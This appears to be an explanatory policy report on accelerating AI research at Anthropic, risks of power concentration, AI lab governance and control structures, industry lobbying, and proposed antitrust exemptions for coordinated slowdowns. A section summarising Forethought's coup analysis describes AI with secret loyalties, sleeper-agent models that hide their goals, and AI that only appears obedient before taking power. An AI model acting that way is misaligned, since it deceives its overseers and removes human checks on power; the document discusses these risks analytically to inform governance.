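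In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the company might already have crossed the threshold by then.

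In early November, Anthropic warned in its filing for a sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. Such a statement warns regulators but also advertises the company to investors, so METR's findings are better evidence than the filing.

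Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one sudden jump in an otherwise steady trend could explain the released models alone. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. A regulator who looks only at products on sale would be relying on old information.

Still, METR's findings don't show that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. If Anthropic had gone twice as fast for a year while everyone else continued at the old speed, it would have gained a year of normal progress on them. Instead, its best public model was roughly tied with OpenAI's in November. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI is speeding up too, in which case neither lab gains much on the other. The labs' unreleased models may also be further apart than the ones they sell.

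### From twice as fast to ten times as fast

A doubling is much smaller than the tenfold speed-up in the example. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much extra research labour a doubling requires. Capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently a lab's methods use it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose methods used to supply half of all progress. For the total rate of progress to double from 1 to 2, their contribution has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, so methods have to improve three times as fast.

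Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives

R = √(L × E)

where R is the speed at which methods improve, L is research labour and E is compute for experiments. With the same E, tripling R takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times at the start of the speed-up. As researchers use up the easier discoveries, they need more labour just to keep going at the new speed, so Cotra puts the current figure at very roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

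Cotra finds this alarming. If AI already does so much for researchers, and each new model does more, a simple extrapolation puts superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) less than a year away.

But by the same formula, the later steps are much harder. For total progress to go ten times as fast, methods would have to improve 19 times as fast, which takes 19², or 361, times the labour. A lab might be able to run that many AI researchers, but they would all need chips to test their ideas. If most of them were waiting for chips, more labour would add less than the formula implies.

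METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge whether the acceleration will peter out.

### Three checks that depend on people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a large lead in AI could become power over a country. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. The most likely culprits would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They identify three risk factors, each of which removes a check that now depends on human cooperation.

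One is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order, leak it or go on strike. A leader who replaced them with AI systems trained to obey would no longer have to persuade anyone. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because people will press for AI systems that follow the law and ethical norms. But it could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a lab replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want stricter ethical limits, but the managers reject the limits because they would reduce productivity.

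Another danger is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group. Today a company's leaders would need engineers to build one in, and any of those engineers could report it. If AI did the engineering, there might be no human witness. Customers and governments would then have to find the loyalty through testing, possibly with much weaker tools than the lab had.

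Researchers have made "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. This shows that hidden loyalties are possible in principle, but not that anyone could keep one hidden through several generations of models while capable outsiders were looking for it.

The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Today, a company that wants the best strategists, lawyers or security specialists has to hire from the same pool as its rivals and the government. Those people can resign, talk to a journalist or go to work for the other side. If a few executives had sole use of AI better than any human expert, they would not have to rely on such people, and nobody else could get advice as good. The feedback loop matters most for this factor because it determines how much better the executives' AI is than everyone else's. Exclusive access also makes secret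 loyalties harder to detect.

All of this requires AI much more capable than what existed when Forethought wrote. Loyal workforces and secret loyalties are dangerous mainly once governments and armies have deployed the systems, and governments can decide what they buy and from how many suppliers. A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Forethought warns that a coup leader whose AI only appeared obedient might win power and then lose it to the AI.

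Forethought also argues that even very powerful people have good reason to support protections now, since none of them can be sure of ending up in charge. That seems right, although the argument becomes less convincing as one company's lead becomes more obvious.

### Depending on the company one needs protection from

Cotra has a related worry about governments. As AI gets better at finding flaws in software, defenders need AI to find and fix them first, and auditors may need AI to spot fraud committed with AI. If one company's models were far better than all others, a government might be able to defend itself adequately only with that company's models. It could still pass laws against the company, but it would need the company's models to check whether the company was obeying them.

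This depends on a large gap. While several labs are close together, a government can use one lab's model to examine another's. Cotra expects the problem to arise only if the feedback loop is fast. One of her proposed remedies, requiring labs to sell any model they use internally, would keep d in the earlier formula close to zero. A government can also demand a company's records, question its employees under oath and cut off its electricity, and none of these powers depends on having the best AI. They would be much less useful against a company whose AI ran the government's systems.

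The 80,000 Hours scenario about the fictional company Apex AI shows how that might happen. In 2029 Apex's models become as good at AI research as human scientists. Its competitors, including some in China, start their own feedback loops within months. Fearing China, the US government then brings all American AI development under a council of officials and lab executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The council's forecasts later save Apex's merger from the president.

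Apex's capability lead is small at first, and it lasts because the government puts the whole industry in one place and lets one company equip it. The scenario requires that the council accept one company's systems for nearly everything, and that nobody with a reason to look for bias in those systems' advice finds it. A government that bought from several suppliers would be much harder to capture in this way.

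80,000 Hours calls the scenario very stylised and lists several ways events could go differently. Labs might shift spending from training models to running them, which could let more companies reach the frontier. AI might also make governments more transparent and direct democracy more practical. People who are powerful today would also fight hard to keep their power.

### Baker, Douglas and Amodei on a single surviving company

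In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that he had heard from "multiple people I trust" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world" one day. Anthropic denies that Amodei ever said anything like it.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* reports that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called the claim "completely false" on 14 August. Baker thanked Douglas "for setting the record straight", but added that "multiple very serious people in Silicon Valley have heard some variation of this". He thought they believed it because it fit Amodei's public messaging.

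Amodei replied on X the next day but didn't directly address the alleged remark, as the podcast's co-host David Sacks later pointed out. He wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power". He attributed this to scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more resources to build them. In his view, open-weight models help somewhat but mostly move power towards whoever has the most chips. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that Amodei distinguished this tendency from a future with only one or a few companies.

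Baker had argued that putting powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and governments could be more dangerous than distributing it widely. Amodei called this a "false choice", because fair institutions can also spread power. He favoured limiting how fast the very best models advance, without constraining developers who are catching up. In the example of the two labs, such a rule would slow the leader and so narrow the gap. Sacks regards Amodei's approach as regulatory capture, in which Anthropic would use the rules to keep competitors out.

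Since Baker accepted the correction, there is no good reason to treat the quotation as Amodei's view. Amodei himself made a weaker claim, but it is better evidence because the head of a leading lab has little to gain from telling regulators that his industry tends to concentrate power.

### Speed against the ability to form a coalition

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, turns the dispute into a more general argument. It concerns when a company or country could become a hegemon, an actor so powerful that no rival or coalition of rivals can constrain it. There is some level of power beyond which an actor's position sustains itself, which the essay calls "escape velocity". The actor gets away if

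time to reach escape velocity < time for others to recognise the threat, coordinate and act

On this view, the same advance in AI is much less dangerous if it takes ten years rather than one. The essay's examples are Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, which succeeded while they expanded faster than their opponents could unite. They lost once their expansion slowed and the threatened states had time to form coalitions, with even the United States and the Soviet Union becoming allies.

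These are wars between states, and a company starts from a weaker position. A government already has courts and police to restrain a company on its own territory, so it doesn't need to raise an army or find allies. But it might lack recognition, the first item on the list. Unreleased models and redacted evidence both slow recognition, while the feedback loop shortens the time available.

The essay suggests that a coalition against Anthropic may already be forming. It cites a price war started by Meta, joint support for open-weight models among the largest AI companies, and Anthropic's disputes with the US government. Companies cut prices and promote open models for ordinary commercial reasons, so this is thin evidence of a deliberate coalition. But competition can hold a leader back even if nobody intends it to.

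A commenter on the essay raises a point in the leader's favour. Large organisations have usually become harder to run as they grow, because people misunderstand each other and pursue their own interests. Copies of one AI could probably cooperate much better than people do, and better than AI systems from different companies. If so, these problems would limit a company's size less than they have in the past, and a coalition of rival labs would coordinate less well than the single lab it was trying to restrain.

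The essay proposes watching growth in companies' revenue and countries' shares of compute. Both are useful, but tracking revenue could fail to detect a company that, like the fictional Larkfield, stopped selling its best models.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few systematic estimates of how likely serious harm is. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study involved 272 AI experts and covered 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated severity and likelihood only for risks within their expertise, first assuming no additional measures against AI risks, then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

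One of the risks was power centralization. Its average severity was 3.47 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), the fourth-highest score and almost level with the top three. The experts put its chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if nothing more was done, and at 11% with pragmatic measures. Each expert could also pick three top concerns from the whole list, and 23.5% included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

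The 18% covers much more than a company taking over a country. The study's definition of power centralization includes growing inequality and an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could happen without a coup or a dominant lab. Its definition of a catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, the collapse of democracy around the world, or even a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration far more narrowly, so its probability should be lower, perhaps much lower.

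The confidence interval measures uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, not how accurate that opinion is. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so they may have set such probabilities too high in general. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the pragmatic measures vague, so experts probably imagined different policies.

The ranking is more informative than the percentages. Power centralization was one of only five risks that stayed above 10% with pragmatic measures in place. One expert thought it would persist because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The panel gave these answers about a year before METR published its assessment, so they don't account for the acceleration at Anthropic.

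## Who can overrule the heads of AI companies: Anthropic and its rivals

The harm a lab could do with a large lead depends partly on whether anyone can overrule the people running it. In an ordinary company, the directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the shareholders can replace the directors. Employees usually have no formal say, but a company can't do much if enough of them refuse to work. At several leading AI companies, the founders hold so many votes that other shareholders can't replace anyone. Anthropic's founders also hold that many votes, but a separate trust chooses most of the company's directors.

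### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Control of the company rests mostly on two other shares, which give their owners no right to the profits.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the sale, describes both. The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They are supposed to help keep the company to its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The share lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven.

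The Class F share belongs to a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined.

The seven founders' voting power doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them. At the sale price, the seven own roughly 9% of the company. After the gifts, they would own less than 2% but still have 50.1% of the vote. Issuing new shares can't dilute that vote either. Their control ends only when the founders' company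 has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days.

The founders decide by majority how to vote their share, so any four of them control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. That number could fall as founders leave. If only three remained, two of them could outvote all the other shareholders. If the founders can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders, who would then decide the matter.

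### Who watches the trust, and who can change it

In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who drafted the trust explain that Anthropic's founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful, and wanted experts without a financial interest to choose most of the board. The founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees now elect their own successors. In Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calls this reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

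In late October, four people sat on the five-seat trust: a health charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are distinguished, but none is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

The trust's share has no expiry date, but investors may be able to override the trust. In June, before Anthropic published its plans for the share sale, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation, which required the trust's consent to convert its share into an ordinary one. The power was presumably in the trust agreement,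 which Anthropic had not published.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the founders can now overrule the trust if employees support them, so employees would decide a serious dispute between the two. Anthropic is giving employees other than the founders Class E shares, which carry votes only on "certain limited matters".

### Removing the chief executive, selling the company and releasing a model

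If all four of the trust's directors lost confidence in Amodei, they could outvote the other three directors and dismiss him. The founders couldn't use their 50.1% to stop the vote, because directors appoint and dismiss a company's executives. Only the trust could remove the four directors for their decision.

An empty board seat would make it harder to dismiss Amodei. In early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats, and under the rules at that time the chief executive broke ties. If the board had split three to three, Amodei could apparently have cast the deciding vote on his own job. With a full board he would probably lose the vote, but the founders might be able to reverse the dismissal by winning over the employees and overruling the trust.

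Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and a majority of shareholder votes. The trust's directors control the board and the founders control the shareholder vote, so a sale would need the support of both groups. The other shareholders couldn't force a sale, even at twice the market price. Big business partners can't easily buy control either. They mostly hold non-voting shares, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

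Suppose Amodei wants to release a model that most of the directors think is dangerous. The trustees couldn't stop the release themselves because, according to the filing, they have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The board could order Amodei to hold the model back and dismiss him if he refused. But Frazier hadn't seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such decisions.

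So Amodei would probably prevail at first. The directors could overrule him if they learned of the danger in time, understood it and agreed on what to do. They would have even less warning about a model that Anthropic used only internally. The internal safety teams and outside auditors that labs have promised the White House might give them more.

### How OpenAI's board lost to its employees

In 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal power to remove the company's chief executive, but the removal did not last. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and investors had no vote on who ran it. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Investors also pressed for his return.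 Four days after his dismissal Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

The directors reversed Altman's dismissal because they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. No court or shareholder vote had overturned their decision. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

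OpenAI's employees protected their leader from the board that was supposed to check him, although employees are often described as a check on leaders themselves. Many held stakes in OpenAI that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. The board had also explained itself poorly. Employees might have reacted differently if it had shown them evidence of a serious danger, so a board might still win a similar dispute. But the episode suggests that Anthropic's four trust directors would need the staff's support as well as enough votes.

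In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26% of it but can appoint and remove every director. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

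This is a clearer power over a dangerous release than anything Frazier found at Anthropic. But unless the committee chooses to use it, Altman or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position.

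OpenAI has tried to keep some of its foundation's directors separate from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

The arrangement may not last. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or later, and one critic told Fortune that if the structure lowered the share price, it wouldn't be surprising if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

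### Voting control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta, Alphabet (which owns Google) and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Meta and Alphabet give their founders shares with ten votes each. According to the companies' filings for 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half at Alphabet.

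SpaceX told the Federal Communications Commission that Elon Musk held more than three-quarters of the votes, but that was before the company acquired xAI and sold shares to the public in June 2026. The share sale raised about $75 billion, roughly 4% of SpaceX's value that November, so it is unlikely to have ended Musk's majority.

| Company | Who controls the shareholder vote | Who can replace the directors |
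|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with 50.1% | The trust for four seats, the founders for three |
| OpenAI | The foundation controls board elections, with 26% of the equity | The foundation |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61% | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, with just over half between them | Page and Brin together |
| SpaceX | Musk, with more than three-quarters before the listing | Musk |

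Zuckerberg and Musk run the companies they control, so either could remove a director who tried to dismiss him. Alphabet is somewhat different because Page stepped down as chief executive in 2019, so the people who control the votes can dismiss the current chief executive. On paper, Altman and Amodei are much easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk.

### Whether founder control protects the mission

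Anthropic defends founder control by arguing that shareholders might push it to put profit ahead of its mission. It calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). The concern about shareholders is reasonable. Delaying a model for safety reasons could cost billions of dollars in sales, and shareholders who had bought in at $83 might well want different directors if the price fell to $50, but the founders could ignore them.

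Investors have often done well under such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But this may be because successful founders are better able to demand extra votes, and share prices don't show whether a company kept to its mission.

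The objection to founder control is that it removes a group of outsiders who could replace the leaders if they prove reckless, incompetent or dishonest. In its filing, Anthropic warns Class A shareholders that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. Shareholders with a large enough stake can still sue if they think the directors have neglected the company's public purpose, but a court would be reluctant to second-guess a business decision. People who own no shares can't sue on that ground, even if a model harms them.

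The loss probably matters less for safety than for honesty and competence. Shareholders as a group have no reason to want a slower or more careful lab. But founders face commercial pressure as well. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails, and concludes that the company won't slow down on its own. Founder control does little to protect against that pressure, because competition would remain even if every shareholder were patient. Anthropic also needs outside money. Google, for instance, can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which gives it influence without any votes.

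Amodei told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, and acknowledged that nobody had elected him. He later said that AI tends to concentrate power. The trust partly addresses this concern, and Amodei gave up real power by accepting it. Still, the share sale left him and six colleagues with a majority of the shareholder vote for as long as enough of them stay.

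### If AI replaced the employees

Forethought's concern about AI workforces loyal to an institution's leaders applies most directly to Meta and SpaceX. Employees may be the only group inside those companies that can resist the leader, since at each company one man can remove the directors. If AI did the employees' work, Zuckerberg and Musk would face almost no internal check, while Page and Brin would still need each other's agreement to control Alphabet.

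The effect of automation is harder to predict at OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI systems had done most of OpenAI's work in 2023 and taken instructions from whoever legally ran the company, the board could have replaced Altman without losing its workforce, so automation would have strengthened the board. If the systems had kept following Altman's orders, he could have ignored his dismissal, at least until a court or the company's cloud provider intervened. When directors and executives disagree, control could therefore depend more on whose orders the AI follows than on who holds a majority of the votes.

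Directors would also lose much of their information. A board meets a few times a year and relies on staff to tell it when something is wrong. With few staff left, it would have to rely on reports written by the chief executive's AI systems, unless it had its own auditors and AI to check them.

Anthropic's employee shares have a related weakness. A vote shared among thousands of employees is an obstacle to founders who want to overrule the trust. But if Anthropic eventually needed only 50 employees, 50 people whom the founders had chosen to keep could hold that vote.

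## Lobbying, election money and the 2026 request for an antitrust exemption

When nobody inside a company can overrule its founders, the law is the main remaining check, and companies can try to influence the people who write it. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies did so by lobbying, funding election campaigns, and asking for permission to slow down together.

### How market power can pay for political power

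According to Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Luigi Zingales argues in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to acquire political power, and that each kind of power then reinforces the other.

Suppose the fictional Larkfield earns $5 billion a year more than it would under competition. If a bill would end that advantage, Larkfield could spend $1 billion a year fighting it and still be $4 billion a year ahead. Its customers would gain from the bill, but each has only a few dollars at stake. A start-up hoping to enter the market would gain less than Larkfield would lose, because competition would bring down prices for both. So Larkfield will probably outspend everyone else, and if it wins, it will earn the extra $5 billion again the next year.

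Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence. He doesn't think it is inevitable. Whether it starts depends on campaign finance law, independent courts and prosecutors, the news media, the prevailing ideology and where political power comes from.

The loop operates in AI only if a company has market power and spends the proceeds on politics, the spending changes the rules, and the new rules protect the company from rivals. Evidence against any of these steps would be evidence that the loop is not operating.

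The evidence on market power is mixed. Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150, roughly what nine equal companies would, while advanced chip packaging scores 8,100 and the most advanced lithography 10,000. But the figure for models covers a dozen providers, and the top three would score at least 3,333 if counted as a separate market.

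OpenAI and Anthropic also lose money, so their political spending comes from investors' capital rather than monopoly profits. Meta fits Zingales's account better because its profits come from advertising on platforms it already dominates.

### What AI companies spent, and for which rules

According to their federal lobbying disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from about $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic in 2024. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $26 million in 2025.

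Much larger sums went into elections:

| Group | Main money from the AI industry | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were the main backers; the group said it raised $125 million in 2025 | A single national framework instead of separate state AI laws |
| American Technology Excellence Project and Meta's other committees | $65 million from Meta, as *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 | State politicians of both parties who favour AI development |
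| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | AI safeguards, and no overriding of state laws without strong federal ones |

Brockman gave as an individual. He and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main fundraising group supporting President Trump.

Money from the AI industry was therefore funding both sides of the dispute over whether states may regulate AI. Opponents of state regulation had mixed results in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Congress left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill, but Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The same month, New York's governor signed a frontier model safety law after weakening it.

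It is hard to say how much of this the money caused. Leading the Future didn't exist when the Senate voted, and some of Trump's advisers wanted to override state laws anyway. The sums are also small for these companies and could easily grow. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was buying more than $20 million of compute every five hours.

Rival AI companies that fund opposite sides may partly cancel out each other's influence, which is a reason to doubt that any one of them is in Zingales's loop. That protection disappears when the leading labs all want the same thing, as they seemed to in 2026, when they sought relief from antitrust law.

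### Why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

The labs' stated purpose was safety. In an essay on AI that designs its own successors, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other labs near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Anthropic wouldn't pause alone because a pause by one lab would mostly put a different lab in the lead.

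Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Agreements to restrict output are a standard example, and labs that pause together are agreeing not to develop or release products.

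Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a year on a new model, mostly to avoid losing customers to the other. If both agree to skip a year, each saves $10 billion, and their customers keep paying for last year's models. The labs save the same amount whether they fear the next model is dangerous or just want to spend less, so a court would find it very difficult to tell a safety agreement from a cartel by looking at who benefits.

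The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves. Felstead discusses a scheme by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models. The labs resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the labs sign a contract with one another, a court might well treat it as illegal per se. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market. The commitments, notifications and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement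 existed.

Safety may not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

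### From a narrow bill to "moat-digging"

In June 2026 Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, proposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies that work together on specified security risks (Latta, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The exemption would cover sharing information and jointly "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development or release of AI. In July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed a similar amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026).

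Ten days later they introduced a separate bill. The announcement, Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and doesn't mention joint delays. Google endorsed the bill, as did groups as different as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported it in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, arguing that fear of antitrust law shouldn't deter legitimate work on AI security. Schnabel's Law Reform Institute had also endorsed the bill.

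The issue became much more prominent in September, when Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and other AI leaders publicly agreed that development needed to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Amodei wrote that coordinating the pace would require an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Senators had already secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill at one stage of the negotiations (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

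Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's. They say the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that several chief executives publicly favoured the same policy.

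The companies' request went further than the bills. They asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity, since they were asking for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Another senior American official was more open, and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

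The moat accusation resembles David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Amodei. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (July 2026) argued that only rich companies could afford mandatory testing and complicated compliance rules, and that limits on open models would push smaller developers out of the market. It compared this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. Even if Amodei is entirely sincere, a rule can still protect the company that proposed it.

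However, an antitrust exemption would be a strange way to shut out competitors, because it would let the leading labs slow down together but wouldn't stop anyone else from catching up. The accusation that the labs want to protect their position makes more sense if they also got rules that held back outsiders, because they could then slow down without losing their lead.

### Would a narrow exemption be safe?

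Suppose three labs agree to hold back for six months any model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Under Latta's text, they would first have to notify the attorney general and the FTC in writing, naming the risk and the scope of the delay. If someone sued, the labs would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for safety. Either agency could also ask a court to stop them.

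One gap in the text is that its express ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies only to the clause on sharing information, not the one on joint delays. Labs that fixed prices during a pause would presumably fail the test of acting exclusively for safety. A harder case would be a pause in which one lab held back its biology model and another its cybersecurity model, leaving each with a market to itself. Congress could close this gap by extending the ban to joint delays.

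The labs would also have to give only notice, without needing approval. The text sets no maximum length for a delay and keeps the notices secret from the public. Customers and smaller rivals could still sue over conduct outside the exemption, but they might not know it had happened.

The protection also ends if the attorney general or the FTC decides that the companies aren't acting in good faith. This helps prevent abuse, but it gives political appointees power over the labs. Under the Senate amendment, companies would notify only the attorney general. A lab that has quarrelled with the administration, as Anthropic has with the Pentagon, might not want to rely on the protection, and every lab would have one more reason to stay on good terms with the president.

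The exemption covers joint defences against some kinds of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to Banks's announcement, Chinese actors have used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Security concerns may well justify stopping them, but doing so would also remove some of the cheap competition that Goldstein and Salib expect to keep leading labs in check.

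A narrow exemption could probably avoid the worst of the cartel problem if officials had to approve each delay in advance, limit its length and disclose its existence. Latta's version depends too much on proving the companies' motives.

### Safety talks without an exemption

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) would refuse the exemption altogether. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

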